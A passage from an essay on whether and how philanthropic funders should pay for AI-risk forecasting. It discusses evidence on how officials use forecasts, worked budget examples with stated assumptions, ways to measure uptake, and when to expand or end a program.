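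The founder of a company that has sold forecasting tools since 2006 defends the large grants by explaining how hard it is to reach governments. A vendor needs former senior officials to arrange introductions, and contracts take months or prove impossible. He says that his companies have worked with more than 150 organizations, and that those that canceled did so because too few employees took part or managers ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate.

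He has an obvious interest in blaming the customers, and nobody has audited his list. But his account agrees with what national security officials told Samotin and colleagues about the tools that intelligence agencies abandoned. His account also makes the investment look worse, because money spent on introductions and contracts, even if well justified, is part of the cost of changing a decision. If an $8 million program changed four decisions, each change cost $2 million.

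A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, another philanthropic organization, would rather pay institutions to adopt forecasting than pay for more accuracy. He knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. When he investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the process more than the probabilities, because it made analysts write useful questions and expose their disagreements. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee described a similar benefit. A funder who pays for this benefit should test for it directly, for example by having outsiders grade analyses from before and after the institution adopted forecasting, without knowing which are which.

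### When acting on a forecast does harm

Another critic thinks AI companies would probably have behaved the same without the institute's advice. The critic adds that the advice could plausibly have made their safety policies worse, though it is hard to say without more details. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. The critic considers estimates this low absurd. Rosenberg replies that the institute's work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree.

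Their agreement doesn't prove they are right, since they may share an error. The larger dispute also continues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and Amodei, who put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. Nobody can score either figure yet. The gap between 0.38% and 3% affects a policy only if the threshold for adopting it lies between them. Outsiders who don't know the companies' thresholds can't tell whether the low estimates mattered.

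Still, the critic is right that a forecast can do harm if someone trusts it too much. Suppose the regulator with the $1 billion safeguard correctly believes that there is a 40% chance of the $4 billion loss, and plans to buy it. A respected panel then puts the chance at 20%, and the regulator believes the panel and waits. The expected loss from waiting is $1.6 billion, which is $600 million more than the safeguard costs. A study of uptake would still count the forecast as a success, because the regulator acted on it.

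Forecasts could easily move AI policy decisions in the wrong direction, since forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. Anyone who measures uptake should therefore also score the forecasts and count these cases separately.

### Experiments on officials

Researchers have run experiments on how officials respond to evidence, mostly about social programs. Vivalt and Aidan Coville worked with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked participants what effect they expected a program to have, showed them evaluation results, and asked again. They compared the change in the answers with the change implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

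Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news. They also gave too little weight to precision, so an imprecise estimate changed their beliefs almost as much as a precise one. If officials treat AI forecasts the same way, they will accept a reassuring forecast more readily than a warning, and they may not notice when a forecaster reports a wide range of uncertainty. However, the experiment measured beliefs about development programs, not decisions about dangerous technology.

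In related work with Sampada KC, Vivalt and Coville asked participants to choose between programs. Policymakers were willing to accept a 6.3 percentage point smaller gain in school enrollment if a local expert recommended the program. Most such programs raise enrollment by less than that. A forecasting team might therefore increase uptake more by persuading an adviser whom officials already trust than by slightly improving its Brier score.

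Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials to value programs that differed in impact, then calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in value for each 1% change in impact. An official who valued programs in proportion to their impact would have an elasticity of 1. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so doubling a program's impact raised its value to them by only about 26%.

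Toma and Bell then tested two aids. One showed two programs side by side, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. These raised the elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53, at which doubling the impact raises the value by about 44%. Forecasters could copy both ideas at almost no cost. They could show the chance of an incident with and without a safeguard, and the safeguard's cost per incident prevented, instead of reporting only that the chance is 6%. No one has tested whether this would change officials' choices on AI.

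A trial in Brazil went further and measured what governments did. Jonas Hjort and colleagues randomly chose which mayors to tell about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Telling mayors about the research raised the share of municipalities that adopted the letters by 10 percentage points. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, so a forecast that supports delaying a profitable AI model would probably have a smaller effect.

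Governments often ignore the results of tests they run themselves. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomized trials of better ways to communicate with residents. The cities adopted the new version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which versions they adopted. Adoption was much more likely when the trial had modified a letter or message the city was already sending. Forecasters should similarly aim to inform decisions that officials or companies already make on a schedule, such as a company's review before each model release.

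### How a funder could measure uptake

These experiments suggest a way to measure uptake for forecasts:

1. Before officials see a forecast, they write down what they would do if they had to decide today, the probability they give to the event, and the probability at which they would change their minds.
2. Forecasters produce their probability separately, and the funder checks whether it is on the other side of the officials' threshold.
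3. The officials receive the forecast and its reasons in time to act.
4. By a date set in advance, someone other than the forecaster records what the officials decided and why.

For example, our regulator might write that it plans to wait, puts the probability at 20%, and would switch at 25%. A forecast of 40% should then change its decision, but a forecast of 22% shouldn't, so waiting after a 22% forecast isn't evidence of whether the regulator used it. If forecasts cross the threshold in 20 of 100 decisions and officials switch in 8 of those 20, the apparent uptake is 40%.

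Some of the eight officials who switched might have done so without the forecast, because of a news story or a new minister. To estimate how many, the funder can randomly choose which officials receive the forecast before deciding and which receive it afterward. If 40% of the first group switch and 10% of the second do, the forecast changed about 30% of the decisions it should have changed.

An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large requires about 60 decisions in which the forecast crosses the threshold. If that happens a fifth of the time, officials have to record about 300 plans. A funder who ignored the thresholds and compared all decisions with and without forecasts would need nearly 1,000 decisions, because most of the forecasts couldn't have changed anything. If forecasts raise switching only from 10% to 20%, the test requires about 390 relevant decisions instead of 60.

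Few AI regulators make 300 similar decisions, but foundations do. Staff at Open Philanthropy have long attached predictions to grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year, and scored them later. A foundation could also record each grantmaker's provisional decision, then provide outside forecasts for a random half of the cases. Vivalt says she is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions in economics. Such a trial needn't cost much, since AI forecasts cost a few dollars and most of the work is getting officials to fill in a short form.

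Officials who talk to each other can spoil the comparison by passing forecasts along. When this is likely, the funder should randomize whole offices, which requires a larger sample of decisions. Whatever the trial's design, forecasters should warn everyone immediately about an urgent danger. Officials will be more honest about their plans if nobody can use the forms to embarrass them, so the funder may have to promise to publish only totals.

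A decision made only once, such as the length of Anthropic's waiting period, can't be randomized. But before any forecasts arrive, the company could give an outside evaluator a note stating its planned length and the forecast level that would lead it to choose a longer one. If the forecast passes that level and the wait stays at the planned 14 days, the evaluator will know that a more accurate forecast wouldn't have helped.

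## Setting the size of a forecasting budget

A funder who has estimated uptake can combine it with the value of the forecasts and their cost:

expected net return = Σ (uptake × value of information) − cost.

The sum covers every decision the program informs. The table applies the formula to one, the regulator's decision on the $1 billion safeguard, using the warning values calculated earlier for a 20% prior. Every number in the table is assumed or calculated from assumptions.

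| Yearly budget | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Value if the regulator acts on warnings | Uptake | Expected benefit | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 70% | 20% | $260 million | 1% | $2.6 million | $1.6 million |
| $10 million | 80% | 10% | $400 million | 5% | $20 million | $10 million |
| $100 million | 90% | 5% | $500 million | 8% | $40 million | −$60 million |

Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million adds $17.4 million of benefit for $9 million more in spending. Raising it again to $100 million adds $20 million of benefit for another $90 million, so of these three budgets the funder should choose $10 million. A budget between $10 million and $100 million might do better. If $20 million bought the same accuracy as $10 million but raised uptake to 8%, the net return would be $12 million.

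Higher uptake accounts for most of the gain from the first increase. If the extra $9 million improved accuracy but left uptake at 1%, the benefit would rise by only $1.4 million.

### How good the assumptions are

The 20% chance of arrival, the $1 billion cost and the $4 billion loss are invented. A real funder would have to get such numbers from the regulator and try a range of values.

Nobody has measured hit rates and false-alarm rates for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, because too few such capabilities have arrived. There is better evidence that accuracy on ordinary short-range questions costs little, since AI forecasters now roughly match superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that small groups of superforecasters, averaging eight per question, scored 0.111, while 49 members of the public scored 0.145 (lower is better). A $1 million program can afford both an AI forecaster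 and eight superforecasters, so raising the hit rate from 70% to 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% would probably take better evidence about the capability itself.

The uptake figures are lower than 27%, the share of successful trials that US cities acted on, because a $1 billion safeguard is much harder to adopt than a new letter. The table is based on the assumptions that a $10 million program can afford people who work with officials regularly, and that spending beyond $10 million raises uptake less because money can't make officials want probabilities.

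In a reply to comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch objects to this kind of calculation, which multiplies a small chance by a big number, because people are very bad at estimating small percentages. That is a serious problem here, because if uptake at a $10 million budget is 2% instead of 5%, the benefit is $8 million and the program loses money.

Vivalt suggests finding out what share of an organization's spending goes through teams that use forecasts, and how much the forecasts change what those teams do. Suppose a foundation spends $400 million a year, 5% of it through such teams, and forecasts make that $20 million 10% more effective. The forecasts are then worth $2 million a year. The foundation's accountants can check the spending figures, but the 10% is still a guess.

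### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the net return in millions of dollars when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | $1 million budget | $10 million budget | $100 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 10 | −60 |
| Stakes three times larger | 6.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Stakes ten times larger | 25 | 190 | 300 |
| Hit rates halved | −0.5 | −2 | −82 |
| Regulator already follows free 70/20 warnings | −1 | −3 | −81 |
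| Uptake halved | 0.3 | 0 | −80 |
| Uptake doubled | 4.2 | 30 | −20 |

If the stakes were ten times larger, the safeguard would cost $10 billion and prevent a $40 billion loss. Raising the forecasting budget from $10 million to $100 million would then add $200 million of benefit for an extra $90 million. The largest of the three budgets becomes the best choice once the stakes are about 4.5 times the original. Ten separate decisions of the original size would have the same effect as one decision ten times larger, if the program could inform all of them equally well at no extra cost.

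When the stakes are only three times larger, the $100 million program has a net return of $20 million but is still too big, because the $10 million program has a net return of $50 million. A funder who asks only whether the whole program pays for itself would miss this.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. If they share this bias, they will miss more arrivals, and adding more forecasters won't help. In the $10 million program, the hit rate might fall to 40% while false alarms stay at 10%. The warnings would then be worth $160 million, and at 5% uptake the program would return $8 million, less than it costs. It would need a hit rate of about 47% to break even.

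Free forecasts weaken the case for the budget slightly more. If the regulator already follows 70/20 warnings from a public trend line, the $10 million program's 80/10 warnings add only $140 million in value, or $7 million at 5% uptake.

Doubling the $10 million program's uptake from 5% to 10% would add $20 million a year. Halving both its misses and its false alarms would add $5 million, and even perfect forecasts would add only $10 million at the same uptake. Nobody knows what doubling uptake would cost, but this funder should be willing to pay up to four times as much for it as for halving the errors. The $1 million program would gain more from perfect forecasts ($3.4 million) than from doubled uptake ($2.6 million), because its warnings are less than half as valuable as perfect ones.

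### What each budget could buy

Staff would be the largest expense in a small program. The Forecasting Research Institute paid its chief executive $158,362 in 2024 and its corporate secretary $85,774, according to Grantable. The budgets below are in millions of dollars and assume an average of $200,000 per employee, including overhead, and $8 per AI forecast.

| Item | $1 million budget | $10 million budget | $100 million budget |
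|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 people (0.6) | 25 people (5.0) | 200 people (40.0) |
| Outside forecasters | 30 people (0.07) | One large expert panel (0.9) | Five large panels (4.5) |
| AI forecasts, updated weekly | 200 questions (0.08) | 1,000 questions (0.4) | 5,000 questions (2.1) |
| Data and tests of AI models | Public data only | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Outside checks on accuracy and uptake | 0.15 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
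| Reserve | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The three employees in the smallest program would be a manager who knows the regulator's decisions, a question writer and an analyst. The thirty forecasters would each earn $200 a month, the rate the RAND Forecasting Initiative offered in 2025. That rate may not last, since a job advertisement on Arc.dev offered superforecasters $140 to $245 an hour for work with AI labs, about six to twelve times RAND's pay per hour.

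The price of the large panel comes from the expert panel described by Murphy and colleagues, which pays experts $2,000 a year, superforecasters $1,000 a year, and members of the public $8 per survey. If all 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public completed twelve surveys, the fees would total about $872,000 a year. That is more than the roughly $536,000 a year that Open Philanthropy granted the panel, but many people skip surveys, which reduces the fees. For example, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first.

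At the median time spent on a survey, the experts earn about $227 an hour and the superforecasters about $56. Since the two groups mostly agree, a funder with little money should start with superforecasters and add a few experts who have evidence the superforecasters lack.

Better aggregation can improve forecasts at no extra cost. In the data used by *AIA Forecaster*, taking the median of the public's forecasts instead of the mean improved the score from 0.159 to 0.145, slightly more than the improvement associated with doubling the size of a Metaculus crowd.

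Some useful projects cost much less than $1 million. Longterm Wiki's *Sage* (2026) lists a $7,275 contract for forecasting questions about AI in 2025. Metaculus has offered $35,000 in prizes for a tournament on labor automation. Open Philanthropy gave $60,000 for an analysis of past forecasts and $150,000 for a study of forecasters who disagree about AI risk. A funder can pay for several such projects before committing to a permanent staff.

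Spending $100 million well is much harder. It would give about thirty organizations the $3.4 million a year that the Forecasting Research Institute receives in general support. There aren't enough experts to spend it all on them. Murphy and colleagues' expanded list of suitable people had about 4,000 names, and paying each person $2,000 would cost only $8 million. Most of the rest would have to go to data, tests and staff, so the program would be largely a measurement agency and the funder should judge it as one.

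### Other uses of the money

A positive return isn't enough if the same money could return more elsewhere. Raising the forecasting budget from $1 million to $10 million returns $1.93 for each extra dollar. If another project would return $2 per dollar, the funder should keep the forecasting budget at $1 million and put the other $9 million into that project.

Capability evaluations are an alternative to forecasts that test what a model can do now. Suppose $10 million a year pays for tests that detect 80% of arrivals and give false alarms in 5% of other years, but a quarter of the detections come after the damage is done. The tests then detect only 60% of arrivals in time, and their results are worth $320 million to a regulator who acts on them. The 80/10 forecasts are worth $400 million because they come in time. If uptake of the forecasts is 5%, the tests would still bring a larger benefit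 if their uptake were above 6.25%. This seems quite possible, since a demonstration is harder to dismiss than a probability.

Uptake would probably be higher still if the regulator agreed beforehand how to respond to a given result. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. They also point out that AI has passed professional exams and other milestones without much change in policy. That history could equally support agreeing on the response in advance. A reasonable compromise is to commit to a meeting by a set date where officials must either adopt the safeguard or explain in writing why not.

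Data on incidents and on how people use AI can improve forecasts and replace some of them. If better data raised the forecasters' hit rate from 40% to 60%, with false alarms at 10% and uptake at 5%, the data would be worth $6 million a year to the regulator. Nobody has tested whether better data would have this effect, but if it did, data collection on the scale of Epoch AI's grant for tracking AI trends, about $2.1 million a year, would easily pay for itself.

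For some policies, officials can wait for the data. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments adjust labor policy to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity rather than to forecasts of AI capabilities. Governments would still need to prepare, because it takes years to set up retraining programs and find the money for unemployment insurance.

The ability to respond quickly may be the strongest rival. In the earlier example, the regulator could spend $100 million on monitoring and an emergency plan, which cut the expected cost from $800 million to $400 million without any forecast. Once that plan exists, all three forecasting budgets lose money:

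| Yearly budget | Value of the warnings with an emergency plan | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 million | $24 million | $1.2 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $8 million |

The plan's benefit also depends on persuading the regulator to adopt it. Raising the chance of adoption by 5 percentage points is worth $20 million a year, as much as the entire benefit of the $10 million forecasting program. This comparison assumes that the plan would limit the damage to $1.5 billion. If a catastrophe happened too fast for any response, the regulator would again have to choose between the safeguard and waiting, and forecasts would regain their value.

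### Starting small

A small program should cover one or two decisions well, since weak warnings about twenty decisions may be worth nothing. The funder should first get an official's plan and threshold in writing. If no official will provide them, the funder has no reason to hire forecasters yet.

A pilot for one decision could cost about $145,000 a year. That would cover half of an employee's time ($100,000), ten forecasters at RAND's rate ($24,000) and weekly AI forecasts on 50 questions ($20,800). This is within the range of grants Coefficient Giving has offered for AI forecasting projects, which were $100,000 to $1 million over six months to two years.

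The pilot needs a free trend forecast as its baseline. It also needs enough short-range questions to compare its forecasts with that baseline within a year, though these questions will be weak evidence about a capability that is several years away.

### When to expand

The funder should expand the program only if its forecasts have beaten the baseline and at least some have crossed an official's threshold for acting. The added money should go to whatever limits the program's return. If officials act on the forecasts but the warnings are often wrong, the funder should pay for better evidence. If accurate forecasts keep crossing thresholds and officials ignore them, it should pay for someone to work inside the agency, or find a different agency.

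Doubling the budget is safer than multiplying it by ten. After each increase, the funder can repeat the halving test and measure uptake again. Each increase is justified only if its expected extra benefit exceeds its extra cost. Past success doesn't show that the next increase will meet this condition, because forecasts probably helped most with the first few decisions.

### Signs of a failing program

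Abramovitch complains that people in forecasting start with a tool and then look for a problem. One sign of this is a long list of questions that nobody asked for. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes a Metaculus tournament round on deep learning in which most questions had few or no comments. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and most of the skill seemed to lie in extending a trend. The lack of discussion is more worrying than the number of forecasters, because it suggests that nobody was waiting for the answers. The number of forecasters probably wasn't the problem, since ten good ones can be enough.

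Interviews can produce better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views on AI risk. They then had people estimate how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A funder could interview officials in the same way, but ask about the decision they have to make instead of extinction. A question belongs in the program if a plausible answer would change the official's decision.

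A program that reports its accuracy without a baseline is also suspect. The funder should insist on a comparison with the free trend forecast on the same questions, including those the program forecast badly.

Some forecasting programs report excellent accuracy every year but never mention a decision. The funder should ask them to report, alongside each year's Brier score, how many decisions had a recorded plan, how many forecasts crossed a threshold, and how many times officials changed their plans. Blank entries are acceptable in the first year, but by the third year they are a good reason to stop funding the program.

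How money is spent can also indicate how well forecasting works. Abramovitch argues that if it worked well, most of the money would go to forecasting teams and important questions instead of platforms and tools. This is a little unfair to new programs, which have to build their tools first. But a program that is still mainly building software after several years, when good free software exists, has probably stopped considering what its users need.

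### When to stop

The funder should set the conditions for stopping before the program starts, because everyone involved will later have reasons to ask for another year. Proving that uptake is too low would take too long. The $10 million program breaks even at an uptake of 2.5%. Even if officials ignored every forecast that should have changed their minds, it would take about 120 such cases to reject 2.5% uptake at the usual 5% significance level, which is more than one regulator will ever supply.

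A funder has to rely on earlier signs to decide whether to continue. It might stop if, after two years, the forecasts don't beat the free baseline, officials won't record their plans, or no forecast has come near a threshold. If the program fails only on accuracy, it could switch to cheap AI forecasts and keep its staff for choosing questions and working with officials. If the forecasts are good but the decision has already been made, the funder should close that part of the program and keep the records, which others can use to test their own forecasters.
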